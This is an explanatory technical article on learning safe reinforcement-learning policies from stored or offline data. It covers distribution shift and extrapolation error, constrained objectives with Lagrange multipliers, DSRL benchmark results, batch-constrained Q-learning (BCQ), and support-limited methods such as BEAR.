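# Learning safe policies from replay buffers and offline data: distribution shift and the methods that address it

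## Stored experience, safety constraints and distribution shift

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a control program, learns which actions bring the most reward. In its classic form, the agent repeatedly acts, observes the result and adjusts its behaviour. This takes a great many trials, and some cause damage. Researchers therefore look for ways to use experience that already exists, such as driving logs, industrial plant records and the runs of an earlier controller. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) names health care, driving and robotics among the fields where new trials are expensive or dangerous.

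A stored dataset contains outcomes only for the actions that were taken, but a new policy can improve on those actions only by taking different ones. The resulting mismatch between the data and the new policy's behaviour is called distribution shift. It matters most for safety, because people work hard to avoid accidents, so the data often lack examples of them.

### States, actions and values

A robot vacuum cleaner in a flat with an open staircase can be modelled as a Markov decision process. Its state is its position, speed and battery charge, and its actions are steering and speed commands. After each action it receives a reward, such as the amount of dirt it picked up, and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. The Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the current state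 and action, a distribution of starting states, the reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot reached the current state.

Most of the methods in this field rest on the Q function. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. That total equals the next reward plus the discounted total from the next state, s′, where the policy takes action a′:

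Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

The expression r + γ Q(s′, a′) is the Bellman target. Suppose the current estimate for driving under the table is 4. The robot drives there, collects 1 unit of dirt, and reaches a spot where its next action has an estimated value of 5. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and the learning algorithm moves the estimate from 4 part of the way towards 5.5. The algorithm can make this update before the run ends because it uses the estimate at s′ in place of the later rewards. But any error in Q(s′, a′) passes into Q(s, a), and from there into the estimates for earlier states.

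A stored step contains the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′, but not the action a′ that a new policy would choose in s′. In Q-learning, a′ is the action with the highest estimated value in s′. In actor-critic methods, a separate network called the actor chooses a′, and the critic is the learned Q function. Either way, the training target can depend on the value of an action that was never taken in s′, so the Q function's estimate of that value is a guess. Researchers call the resulting mistake extrapolation error.

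### The replay buffer, and who collects the data

Learning repeatedly from stored steps goes back to Lin (1992), who trained agents to survive in a simulated world of food, obstacles and moving enemies in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*. The basic methods of the time used each experience once and threw it away. Lin thought this wasteful, since some experiences are rare and obtaining others involves damage. Lin instead stored each step in what is now called a replay buffer and presented it to the learning algorithm many times.

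Lin's conditions for replaying experience bear directly on safety. The environment must not change much, or old experience becomes misleading. The agent should also replay only actions that its current policy would still take. Replaying old bad actions does not harm Q-learning with a lookup table, but in a neural network, adjusting the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for many others. Lin therefore skipped actions whose probability under the current policy fell below a cut-off. The Q-learning agent performed about equally well with cut-offs of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and badly without a cut-off.

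Replaying the same experience too often can also mislead an agent. Suppose an action brings a heavy penalty 80% of the time. If the agent happens to escape the penalty once and trains on that escape many times, it will rate the action as harmless. A large log without accidents can produce the same error.

The standard methods that Levine and colleagues describe have no such cut-off and use whatever data is in the buffer. Their tutorial distinguishes three settings by where the data comes from and whether more can be added.

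| Setting | Who collected the data | Can more data come? |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy learning | The current policy | Yes, after every update |
| Off-policy learning | Earlier versions of the policy, or other policies | Usually yes |
| Offline (batch) learning | A behaviour policy, sometimes unknown | No |

Offline learning is strictly the extreme case of off-policy learning, but the difference in the last column matters a lot in practice. If the vacuum cleaner's critic overrates a manoeuvre while the robot is still running, the robot will try it, and the disappointing result will enter the buffer and correct the estimate. At the top of the stairs, the robot would be destroyed in the process. In offline learning, the robot collects no new data to correct the estimate, so the error stays in the policy until deployment.

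### A price on cost, or a ban on violations

Safe reinforcement learning keeps a second number beside the reward. The cost c records a breach of the safety constraint, for instance 1 for each step in which the robot hits something and 0 otherwise. The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process. Writing τ for one run of the policy, R(τ) for its total reward, C(τ) for its total cost and κ for the limit, the problem is:

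maximise E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ

The usual way to solve it is to replace the limit with a penalty in the objective. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) writes the combined objective as E[R(τ)] − λ(E[C(τ)] − κ), where λ ≥ 0 is the Lagrange multiplier. This is equivalent to replacing each reward r with r − λ(c − (1 − γ)κ), where (1 − γ)κ is the limit's share for a single step. With λ = 3, one collision weighs as much as three units of dirt. The algorithm raises λ while expected cost is above the limit and lowers it while expected cost is below.

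According to *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a high starting value for the Lagrange multiplier λ makes exploration safer but may keep the agent from finishing its task, while a low one delays the search for safe policies. If λ changes too fast, it oscillates, and if it changes too slowly, training takes longer. The method can still work well where the agent is free to experiment. In the paper's simulated running tasks, adding a multiplier to the common algorithm PPO cut cost by 98% and reward by 45%. Offline, the agent can't do new runs to measure cost, so λ has to be adjusted using an estimate. Chemingui and colleagues describe such estimates as highly unstable, and report that Lagrangian methods in this setting tend either to oscillate or to settle on policies with almost no reward.

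A limit on expected cost is also a weak guarantee, because it constrains only the average over runs. If the limit κ is 1, a vacuum cleaner that bumps one chair leg on every run meets it, and so does one that has 99 clean runs followed by a run with 100 violations. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of stating a safety constraint. A strict one requires the cost to stay within its threshold at every step with probability one. An intermediate one limits the probability that a run contains any unsafe state. The limit on expected total cost is popular largely because it is convenient. It gives cost the same mathematical form as reward, so a Lagrange multiplier can combine the two into one value function.

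A simple inequality connects the formulations:

P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E(number of unsafe steps)

If the expected number of unsafe steps per run is at most 0.01, then at most one run in a hundred contains a violation. A limit of 25 puts no useful bound on the probability of a violation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this link between expected cost and violation probability. It assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) to unsafe states and −δ/(T+1) to safe ones, and requires the expected total to be zero or less. Over T+1 steps, this keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below δ, and therefore the probability of any violation too. With discounting, the guarantee weakens by an amount that goes to zero as γ approaches 1. The converse does not hold, because a policy that fails very rarely but stays in the unsafe region for a long time when it does can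 satisfy the probability limit and break the cost limit.

Setting κ to zero bans violations, because costs are never negative and can average zero only if violations practically never happen. It then also matters whether a state is feasible, meaning that at least one policy can avoid every future violation from there. For example, a robot vacuum moving at full speed about 10 cm from the stairs has not yet violated the constraint, but its state is infeasible if it can no longer stop or turn in time.

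### Where a policy goes and what the data cover

To compare a policy with a dataset one needs a measure of where the policy spends its time. The stationary distribution supplies it, as the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state-action pair:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to one. The long-run discounted cost is then the average of c under d, divided by 1 − γ, so an estimate of d also gives an estimate of how dangerous the policy is.

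The support of the data distribution is the set of state-action pairs to which it gives non-zero probability. If the owner always steered the vacuum cleaner away from the landing, driving towards the stairs lies outside the support. When positions and speeds are continuous, a finite log hardly ever contains exactly the same pair twice, so in practice how well the data cover a pair is a matter of degree and depends on whether the log contains close neighbours.

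Distribution shift has two forms, which cause problems at different times. A shift in actions arises during training, through the next action a′ in the Bellman target. *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that this shift begins as soon as an agent uses a replay buffer, because the current policy supplies a′ while older policies supplied the stored actions. A live buffer keeps receiving new data as the policy changes, but a fixed dataset does not, so the gap between the policy and the data can grow arbitrarily large.

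The distribution of states can shift when the policy runs, because one slightly unusual action can lead to a slightly unfamiliar state, where the next action is less reliable. This affects even behaviour cloning, which learns the actions in the data by supervised learning and uses no Bellman target. Levine and colleagues present a bound for the favourable case in which every stored state is paired with the optimal action. If the clone errs with probability ε on states like those in the data, the bound on its expected number of mistakes over H steps grows as H²ε. If the learner can instead gather states under its own policy and obtain correct actions for them, the bound grows only as Hε. For a run of 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, Hε is 1 and H²ε is 1,000, or a mistake at every step. Many clones do far better than these worst cases, but a low error rate on the data does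 not guarantee few mistakes over a long run.

A driving experiment in *RT-Safe* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must react in real time, fits this account. *RT-Safe* first trained a policy offline on an expert's driving alone. This policy's collision rate per 100 metres of progress was 4.8 times lower than that of a vision-language model working from a prompt. *RT-Safe* then ran the policy on the training maps for 120 episodes, added both the successes and the failures to the expert data, and trained a new policy from the same starting point. Task success and safety both improved substantially. The proposed explanation is that the new episodes contained situations the expert rarely got into, though the experiment did not isolate this effect.

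### Four kinds of stored data

How much distribution shift is harmful, and whether it can be detected, depends on what the stored data contain. Mixed logs include both safe and unsafe behaviour, so they give a cost critic the examples it needs from both sides of the safety boundary. For emergency braking and swerving, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) assembled about 4.4 million steps from extreme manoeuvres with a real vehicle, including some mirrored or shifted copies. Roughly 65% of the steps came from non-collision trajectories and 35% from collisions.

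Data from a policy that violates safety constraints contain mostly unsafe behavior. In tests by Ji and colleagues, a four-legged robot trained with PPO for speed alone had a cost of about 944 per episode, against a limit of 25. A policy cloned from that robot would copy its violations. A learner with a cost critic would have many examples of unsafe behavior but few of how to avoid it.

Safe-only data, by contrast, contain no examples of unsafe states. Such data usually come from careful operation or careful data collection. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan et al., 2026) describes robot recordings in which someone intervenes whenever the robot comes close to an obstacle. The last recorded state is safe, but without the intervention the robot's momentum would have carried it into a collision. Crashing hundreds of cars or robot arms is not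 an acceptable way to collect the missing cases. Cloning safe-only data does not guarantee a safe policy either. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) fits a behaviour policy to transitions that never visit unsafe states, but notes that the fitted policy can still give some probability to states outside the dataset. It therefore uses the cloned policy only to limit which actions a second policy may learn.

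The fourth kind is a buffer that grows during training. Its contents change with the policy, so the shift is usually milder, but the early entries come from policies the agent has since abandoned. Problems can also begin when a policy trained offline starts to collect its own data. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) found a clear difference between the state-action distributions of the offline and newly collected data, and warns that updates in the unfamiliar region can destroy a good initial policy. The risk is greater when the offline data came from a single policy, because the data then covers a narrow distribution that the agent can easily leave.

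### Safety-Gymnasium and DSRL

Most of the experimental evidence comes from a few related simulators. Ji and colleagues built one of them, Safety-Gymnasium, on the physics engine MuJoCo as a successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym. It has legged robots and two simpler ones: Point, which turns and moves forwards or backwards in a plane, and Car, which steers with two driven wheels. In the Goal tasks the robot drives to a series of target positions, in Button it touches the highlighted button, in Push it moves a box, and in Circle it follows a circular path between walls. The robot incurs a cost when it enters a hazard zone, touches a pillar, disturbs a fragile vase, crosses a wall or runs into a moving obstacle called a gremlin. In the Velocity tasks a running robot earns reward for speed but incurs a cost if it goes too fast.

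Safety-Gymnasium is an interactive simulator, but offline research needs recorded data. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) provides this data in DSRL, a collection of more than 75,000 trajectories from 38 tasks. Of these tasks, 21 come from Safety-Gymnasium, 8 from BulletSafetyGym, which is similar but shorter, and 9 from the driving simulator MetaDrive. Liu, Guo and colleagues trained several safe-learning algorithms on each task with varying cost limits, pooled the runs, and removed trajectories that crowded together at similar levels of reward and cost. The resulting mix is spread unusually evenly from cautious runs to reckless ones, which would rarely be true of a company's operating records.

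DSRL scores reward on a scale between the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task. Normalised cost is the policy's cost divided by the limit κ, with a small constant added to both to avoid division by zero. A policy counts as safe if its normalised cost is at most 1. The published figures average over three limits (20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium; 10, 20 and 40 for the other two), three random seeds and 20 test episodes. Averaging over limits is lenient because a policy can count as safe while exceeding one of them. For example, a policy with a constant cost of 30 scores 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 at the three Safety-Gymnasium limits. Its mean of 0.875 counts as safe, although its cost is 50% above the strictest limit.

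DSRL compares behaviour cloning on all trajectories with cloning only on safe ones, meaning those whose total cost stays within the limit. On the 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, cloning all trajectories gave an average reward of 0.46 and a normalised cost of 3.03, while cloning only safe ones gave 0.34 and 0.75. Selecting safe trajectories thus reduced both cost and reward on average, but in one of the Circle tasks the resulting policy still reached a cost of 3.38. Even a trajectory with dozens of violations counts as safe when the limit is 80.

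Methods that rely on a learned Q function were sometimes unsafe and sometimes too cautious. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the cost threshold, which requires accurate estimates. A small bias in estimated reward rarely changes the result much, but if the critic underestimates cost, the penalty nearly vanishes, and if it overestimates cost, the policy becomes too cautious. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same asymmetry, in which cost determines which policies are permitted and reward ranks them. Its method, which imitates safe trajectories, met the safety requirement on 35 of the 38 tasks.

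That success depends on data that records the costs. To study what happens without such data, Xue and colleagues deleted the unsafe data from 17 of the Safety-Gymnasium datasets. They also replaced the three limits with a single divisor of 10, so a "safe" score allows an average total cost of up to 10 per episode, even though they set the learner's constraint to zero.

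## The Hopper experiments and batch-constrained Q-learning

Q-learning can in principle use data from any source, because the Bellman target does not depend on what chose the stored action. But researchers mostly ran its deep-learning variants on a buffer filled by recent versions of the same policy, so their success was weak evidence that they would work on data from elsewhere. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) tested a standard algorithm on three sets of stored data from a simulated robot, and the algorithm did badly on all three.

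### Three datasets from one robot

Hopper is a one-legged robot that earns reward for hopping forward. Fujimoto and colleagues controlled it with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a widely used actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions such as joint torques. In each test, a behavioural agent collected the data, and an off-policy agent with its own random starting weights learned from that data. The off-policy agent controlled the robot only in evaluation runs, which were not added to its training data.

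For the first dataset, the "final buffer", the behavioural agent trained for 1 million steps with heavy random noise added to its actions, so that the data would cover many states and actions. The off-policy agent then learned from the whole dataset. In the concurrent test, the two agents trained side by side for 1 million steps. The behavioural agent acted with a more typical amount of noise, and both agents learned from a single buffer that stored its every step. For the imitation test, a fully trained agent served as the expert and recorded 1 million transitions.

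The off-policy agent performed much worse than the behavioural agent in every test, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. Fujimoto and colleagues checked the estimates by starting from stored state-action pairs, running the policy to the end of the episode and adding up the discounted reward. With the final buffer, the estimates fluctuated widely although the data was varied. With the expert data, the agent soon preferred actions the expert did not take, its estimates rose sharply, and it failed to learn. Plain behaviour cloning did better on the expert data than any other method in the study.

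The concurrent result was the most surprising. The data could explain the other two failures, since the final buffer is full of noisy actions and the expert's record is narrow. But in the concurrent test, the behavioural agent learned from the same buffer with the same algorithm and its value estimates stayed stable, so both the data and the algorithm were evidently good enough. The off-policy agent still fell far behind in every trial. The two agents differed only in their random starting weights and in which of them controlled the robot. When the behavioural agent overrated an action, it tried that action, and the result went into the buffer. The off-policy agent overrated other actions, which the behavioural agent often didn't try, so the buffer often lacked the results needed to correct those estimates.

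### Absent data, model bias and training mismatch

Fujimoto and colleagues trace extrapolation error to a mismatch between the dataset and the state-action pairs the current policy would visit. They name three causes.

The first is absent data. If the log contains nothing close to the pair (s′, a′) in the Bellman target, the critic's estimate for that pair can be arbitrarily wrong.

Model bias arises when the outcome of an action is partly random. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner's wheels slip on a polished floor one time in ten, but the log holds only five crossings, all without a slip. An agent trained on this log learns as if the wheels never slip.

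Training mismatch can cause errors even when the log is large enough. Training minimises the average error over the stored steps, so common situations count most. If the vacuum cleaner spent nearly all its logged time in the middle of the room, its critic will be most accurate there, but a new policy may spend its time along the walls. Giving more weight to the steps near the walls helps only if the log contains some.

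Neural networks make these problems worse, but simpler methods have them too. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states, A and B, and two actions, 0 and 1. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 in state A, and everything else earns nothing. The log contains one optimal loop, in which the agent takes action 1 in A, moves to B, then takes action 0 and returns to A. Kernel-based reinforcement learning, an older method, estimates an action's value by averaging over stored uses of that action, giving more weight to nearby states. Since the log contains each action only once, the method gives each action the same value in both states. With γ = 0.99, these values are about 50.3 for action 1 and 49.7 for action 0. The agent therefore always picks action 1, even in B, where the log contains only the optimal action, 0.

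### The error in symbols

For problems small enough to keep every value in a table, Fujimoto and colleagues derive the error exactly. They use the log to define a Markov decision process in which the probability of reaching s′ after action a in state s is the fraction of logged transitions from (s, a) that led to s′. If the log never contains the pair (s, a), taking a in s ends the episode with a reward equal to the pair's initial value in the table. Q-learning on a fixed log converges to the optimal values of this process, which may differ greatly from those of the real environment.

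Let p and Q be the real transition probabilities and the real values of a policy, and let p̂ and Q̂ be their counterparts in the log's world. V(s′) is the average of Q(s′, a′) over the actions that the policy takes in s′, and V̂(s′) is the same average of Q̂. With all sums running over s′, the two Bellman equations are:

Q(s, a) = Σ p(s′|s, a) [r + γ V(s′)]

Q̂(s, a) = Σ p̂(s′|s, a) [r + γ V̂(s′)]

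The extrapolation error is ε(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q̂(s, a), so it is negative when the log makes an action look too good. Writing ε(s′) for the average error over the policy's actions in s′, we can replace V(s′) in the first equation by V̂(s′) + ε(s′). Subtracting the second equation then gives:

ε(s, a) = Σ [p(s′|s, a) − p̂(s′|s, a)] [r + γ V̂(s′)] + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) ε(s′)

The first sum is the error made at this step, which depends on how far the log's transition probabilities are from the real ones and on the estimated values of the next states. The second sum is the error passed back from later states. Absent data and model bias both enter through p̂. Training mismatch has no term because a table has a separate entry for each state-action pair, so fitting one entry does not change the others.

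### An untried action with an estimate of 150

Suppose the log contains an action, "stay", that earns 1 per step and leaves the agent where it is. With γ = 0.99, staying forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Another action, which is not in the log, ends the run and earns nothing, so its true value is 0, but the network estimates it at 150. The Bellman target for "stay" uses the highest estimated value among the next actions, so it becomes 1 + 0.99 × 150 = 149.5, which is also far too high. Because 150 is still more than 149.5, the agent picks the untried action.

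The formula gives the same numbers. For the untried action, the error is 0 − 150 = −150. For "stay", the log's transition is correct, so the first sum is zero and the whole error comes from the next step, which is 0.99 × (−150) = −148.5. An agent that stays once and then takes the untried action earns 1 in total, and the estimate is 149.5, so subtracting them directly also gives 1 − 149.5 = −148.5.

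If the agent can still act, it takes the untried action, receives no reward, and stores the result. The target for that action is now 0, so its estimate falls. When it drops below the estimate for "stay", the agent goes back to staying. The inflated estimate for "stay" then shrinks too, but slowly, because each full update removes only 1% of the excess over 100. Its next target is 1 + 0.99 × 149.5, or about 149.0. Overestimates can even help an agent that can still act, because they lead it to explore.

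With a fixed dataset, no stored step contains the action, so no update ever compares the guess of 150 with a real outcome. In a table the guess would stay at 150 forever. In a neural network it can grow, because raising the estimate for "stay" to 149.5 also tends to raise the estimates for similar inputs. If the guess rises to 160 as a result, the next target for "stay" is 159.4, and so on upwards. Errors in the other direction do less harm, since the agent simply ignores an untried action that it underrates. Extrapolation errors need not be positive on average, but choosing the highest estimate selects the ones that are. (For a cost critic the dangerous direction is reversed, because an agent that avoids cost prefers actions whose cost it underestimates.)

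### Is the Bellman target to blame?

In this account, errors spread through the Bellman target. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested how much that matters by repeating the concurrent experiment on 57 Atari games. They used a version of DQN, a Q-learning algorithm for discrete actions such as joystick moves. One agent played, and a passive agent trained on the same data in the same order. The passive agent again generally failed to learn adequately. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average.

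Ostrovski and colleagues then computed the passive agent's targets with the active agent's network. This eliminated the overestimation but only slightly narrowed the performance gap. In another test, they copied a trained agent, froze the original, and trained the copy on data from the original's play. The copy started near-optimal but quickly got worse in all but the easiest games. Its performance collapsed even when it learned by regression on the returns the original had earned, with no estimated values in the target.

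Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the Bellman target amplifies the problem but does not cause it. The underlying cause is that narrow training data poorly constrain the network's value estimates for actions the data seldom contain. A few of those estimates are too high, and an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will choose the overestimated ones. Correcting the training targets is therefore not enough, and the method must also limit which actions the finished policy may choose.

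When 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and when half did, the gap vanished. This supports the explanation of the concurrent Hopper result, and it is discouraging for anyone who cannot run new trials.

### How BCQ chooses an action

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed keeping the policy close to the state-action pairs in the data. Their algorithm, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), uses the critic to choose only among actions that resemble those logged for the current state. It applies this limit both when computing the Bellman target and when running the finished policy.

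BCQ begins with a variational autoencoder, a generative model of the stored actions. Its encoder turns a stored state and action into a short random code, and its decoder rebuilds the action from the state and the code. After training, the decoder can use a new state and a random code to produce an action like the stored ones. BCQ clips the code to a narrow range so that these actions stay typical.

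For each state, BCQ draws ten such actions. A second network then adjusts each one slightly, by at most a fixed amount Φ, to increase its estimated value. This lets the policy reach somewhat better actions without drawing a huge number of samples. BCQ would amount to behaviour cloning if it used one sample and no adjustment, and it would approach ordinary Q-learning, including its errors, if samples and adjustments were unlimited. When Fujimoto and colleagues increased Φ on the expert data, performance dropped and the value estimates became less stable.

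Two Q-networks then score each adjusted candidate. For training, BCQ combines the two scores as follows:

score = 0.75 × (lower estimate) + 0.25 × (higher estimate)

The Bellman target uses the candidate with the highest combined score. Suppose the two networks give one candidate 10 and 6, and another 9 and 8. The combined scores are 7 and 8.25, so BCQ uses the second candidate, although the first has the highest single estimate. The two networks tend to disagree most where data are scarce, so the rule favours actions that lead to familiar states. When the trained agent acts, BCQ again draws and adjusts ten candidates, then takes the one that the first Q-network rates highest.

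In the example with the guess of 150, the generative model would be unlikely to propose the untried action. The target for "stay" would then be 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, which is correct.

Fujimoto and colleagues also tried a more direct approach, training the policy to choose actions to which four or ten separately trained Q-networks gave similar values. This stabilised the value estimates but did not keep the agent to the expert's actions, and the method performed worse than BCQ.

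### What the theory guarantees

The guarantee applies to a simpler version of BCQ that stores its values in a table. Its update is ordinary Q-learning, except that the maximum in the target runs only over actions that the log contains in state s′:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), over all a′ for which (s′, a′) is in the log

If the log contains every possible transition, the restriction excludes nothing, and the method converges to the best policy overall, as Q-learning does. The more useful theorem covers incomplete logs and needs three conditions:

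- The environment is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result.
- Every next state in the log either ends the run or is also the start of another stored step. Complete recorded runs satisfy this automatically.
- Training keeps sampling every stored step, and the learning rate decreases on a standard schedule.

The method then converges to the best policy that uses only stored state-action pairs. From any state in the log, that policy's return is at least as high as the behaviour policy's. It can be higher because the policy can combine a good start from one run with a good ending from another where both pass through the same state.

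Determinism matters because one observation of a state-action pair is then enough to know its outcome. In the error formula, p̂ equals p for every stored pair, so both sums are zero as long as the policy uses only pairs in the log. If outcomes are random, matching p̂ to p may take infinitely many samples, and even a policy that uses only logged pairs can have wrong values.

The theorem covers only reward, and its guarantee does not extend to the neural version of BCQ. That version works with continuous states that almost never repeat exactly, and its generative model only approximates the data. With slightly different settings, it sometimes became unstable on another simulated robot, HalfCheetah, after 750,000 or more training steps. Fujimoto and colleagues suspect that the generative model had begun to produce actions unlike those in the log.

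### Results on robots and Atari games

Fujimoto and colleagues ran BCQ on the three Hopper datasets, on matching datasets from two other simulated robots, and on a fourth kind of dataset with flawed demonstrations. An expert recorded 100,000 transitions for this last kind, taking a random action 30% of the time, with noise added to its other actions. BCQ was the only method to match or beat the behaviour policy in every case, and it clearly outperformed the flawed demonstrator. Its value estimates stayed stable throughout.

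Coverage also mattered. On two toy problems, a pendulum and a two-jointed arm, both BCQ and unmodified DDPG learned from just 5,000 steps of random actions. Random actions leave few gaps in the data when the problem is this small, but a robot with many joints has far more combinations of states and actions to cover.

*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) extended the comparison to nine Atari games. A partly trained DQN agent played with some random moves and recorded 10 million transitions per game. Because these games have few possible actions, BCQ does not need to sample or adjust actions. It estimates how likely the behaviour policy is to take each action, and excludes any action whose probability is at most 0.3 times that of the most likely action. If the most likely action has a probability of 0.6, the cut-off is 0.18.

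BCQ outperformed every other method in all nine games, while DQN and two of its variants did poorly. Agarwal and colleagues had earlier found that these algorithms learn well offline, but they used the entire training history of a DQN agent, about 50 million transitions from a long series of changing policies. The newer test used data from a single policy, which is closer to how companies usually collect data.

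On most games, BCQ only matched the partly trained agent playing without its random moves. Fujimoto and colleagues describe this as closer to robust imitation than to true reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if the behaviour policy never takes the best action in some state, BCQ cannot discover that action, however much data the policy generates.

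### BCQ in recent comparisons

Later methods loosened the restriction. BEAR lets the policy move more freely within the support of the data, CQL lowers the estimated values of unfamiliar actions, and IQL avoids evaluating such actions during training. BCQ's basic approach is still used, with better generative models. *Value Flows* (2025), for instance, trains a flow model to turn random noise into actions like those in the data. It then samples several actions and takes the one with the highest estimated value.

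BCQ now serves mostly as a baseline, and a respectable one where the goal is steady improvement on existing practice. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (Li, Benosman and colleagues, 2026) compared it with CQL and TD3+BC, a method that adds an imitation term to an actor-critic algorithm. The task was to decide how much to slow the package-labelling lanes in an Amazon warehouse to keep the conveyors beyond them from jamming. From about 65,000 logged samples, BCQ raised the estimated long-run value by 10.5% over existing practice, against 23.0% for CQL and 9.9% for TD3+BC. BCQ was the most consistent, with gains between 10.1% and 10.9% across five training runs, while CQL's ranged from 19.4% to 26.9%. Unlike CQL, however, BCQ hardly improved as the training set grew. All these figures are estimates from logs, since Li and colleagues did not run any of the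 policies in the warehouse.

BCQ does badly on safety tasks. Researchers usually test a version called BCQ-Lag, which adds a cost penalty with a Lagrange multiplier. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, ran it on 26 tasks from the DSRL collection. They set cost limits of 10 per episode for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other two simulators. BCQ-Lag stayed within the limit on one of the 26 tasks.

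| Simulator | Cloning all data: reward | Cloning all data: cost | BCQ-Lag: reward | BCQ-Lag: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (9 tasks) | 0.49 | 7.67 | 0.52 | 12.58 |
| BulletSafetyGym (8 tasks) | 0.72 | 10.58 | 0.71 | 10.63 |
| MetaDrive (9 tasks) | 0.40 | 3.21 | 0.59 | 7.48 |

On the Hopper speed-limit task, BCQ-Lag had a normalised cost of 14.96, or about 150 per episode, and cloning had 14.27. Su and colleagues used the looser standard cost limits and found 5.02 for BCQ-Lag and 6.39 for cloning. Over all 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, their average for BCQ-Lag was 3.29, slightly worse than cloning all the data (3.03) and far worse than cloning only the safe runs (0.75). In these tests, removing unsafe runs from the data improved safety much more than training on all of it with a critic and a cost penalty.

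The penalty may be part of the problem, because it depends on unreliable cost estimates. But BCQ's restriction does not compensate for a weak penalty, because it only tests whether an action is common in the data. The DSRL datasets include many reckless runs, so speeding is common in them and BCQ's generative model will propose it.

The restriction can also exclude the safe action. Suppose that in the logged data, a robot vacuum cleaner near the stairs keeps driving 80% of the time, turns away 15% and stops 5%. With the Atari cut-off of 0.3, an action needs a probability above 0.24 (0.3 × 0.8) to remain available, so BCQ would rule out turning and stopping, and the robot would keep driving.

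## Support limits, pessimistic values and in-sample learning

BCQ can rule out a safe action just because it is rare in the data, as it did for the vacuum cleaner near the stairs. Instead of BCQ's restriction, BEAR uses a support limit, CQL uses pessimistic value estimates, and IQL uses in-sample learning. Many safe offline methods add a cost critic to one of these three.

### Staying close or staying inside

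Suppose that near the stairs the logged robot brakes 5% of the time, which is safe, and drives on 95% of the time, which is risky. A common way to keep a new policy near the data is to limit the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a new policy π and a behaviour policy β in one state, it is:

KL(π, β) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a) / β(a)], summed over the actions

If the new policy brakes with probability p, this becomes:

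KL = p ln(p / 0.05) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / 0.95)

| Probability of braking | First term | Second term | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.277 | −0.137 | 0.140 |
| 37.75% | 0.763 | −0.263 | 0.500 |
| 100% | 2.996 | 0 | 2.996 |

With a limit of 0.5, the robot can brake at most about 38% of the time. It must keep driving the rest of the time, even if its critic assigns braking a higher value. To brake every time, it would need a limit of about 3.

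A support limit only checks whether β(a) is above a small cut-off. A cut-off of 1% allows braking, so the new policy can brake 100% of the time, but a cut-off of 10% rules braking out.

This freedom is dangerous if the frequencies are reversed. If the logged robot brakes 95% of the time and otherwise drives on, the support limit lets the new policy always drive on, while the KL limit lets it drive on only about 38% of the time. A support limit therefore relies on the critic to choose safely among the permitted actions. A closeness limit also benefits from any care taken by whoever produced the data.

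### BEAR

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, argue for the support limit with a bound on how far the learned policy's value can fall short of the best possible. One part of the bound grows as the permitted policies move away from the data, because errors in the Bellman targets then have more weight. The other part grows as the limit excludes better policies. Raising the cut-off shrinks the first part and enlarges the second.

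With continuous actions, BEAR cannot look up β(a). It fits a model to the logged actions, draws a few actions from it, and compares them with a few from the new policy. The comparison uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average k(x, x′) − 2 × average k(x, y) + average k(y, y′)

Here x and x′ are actions from the policy, y and y′ are actions from the model of the data, and k is a similarity score that is 1 for identical actions and falls towards 0 as they differ more. The actor maximises the lowest estimate from several Q-networks while keeping the average MMD at or below 0.05.

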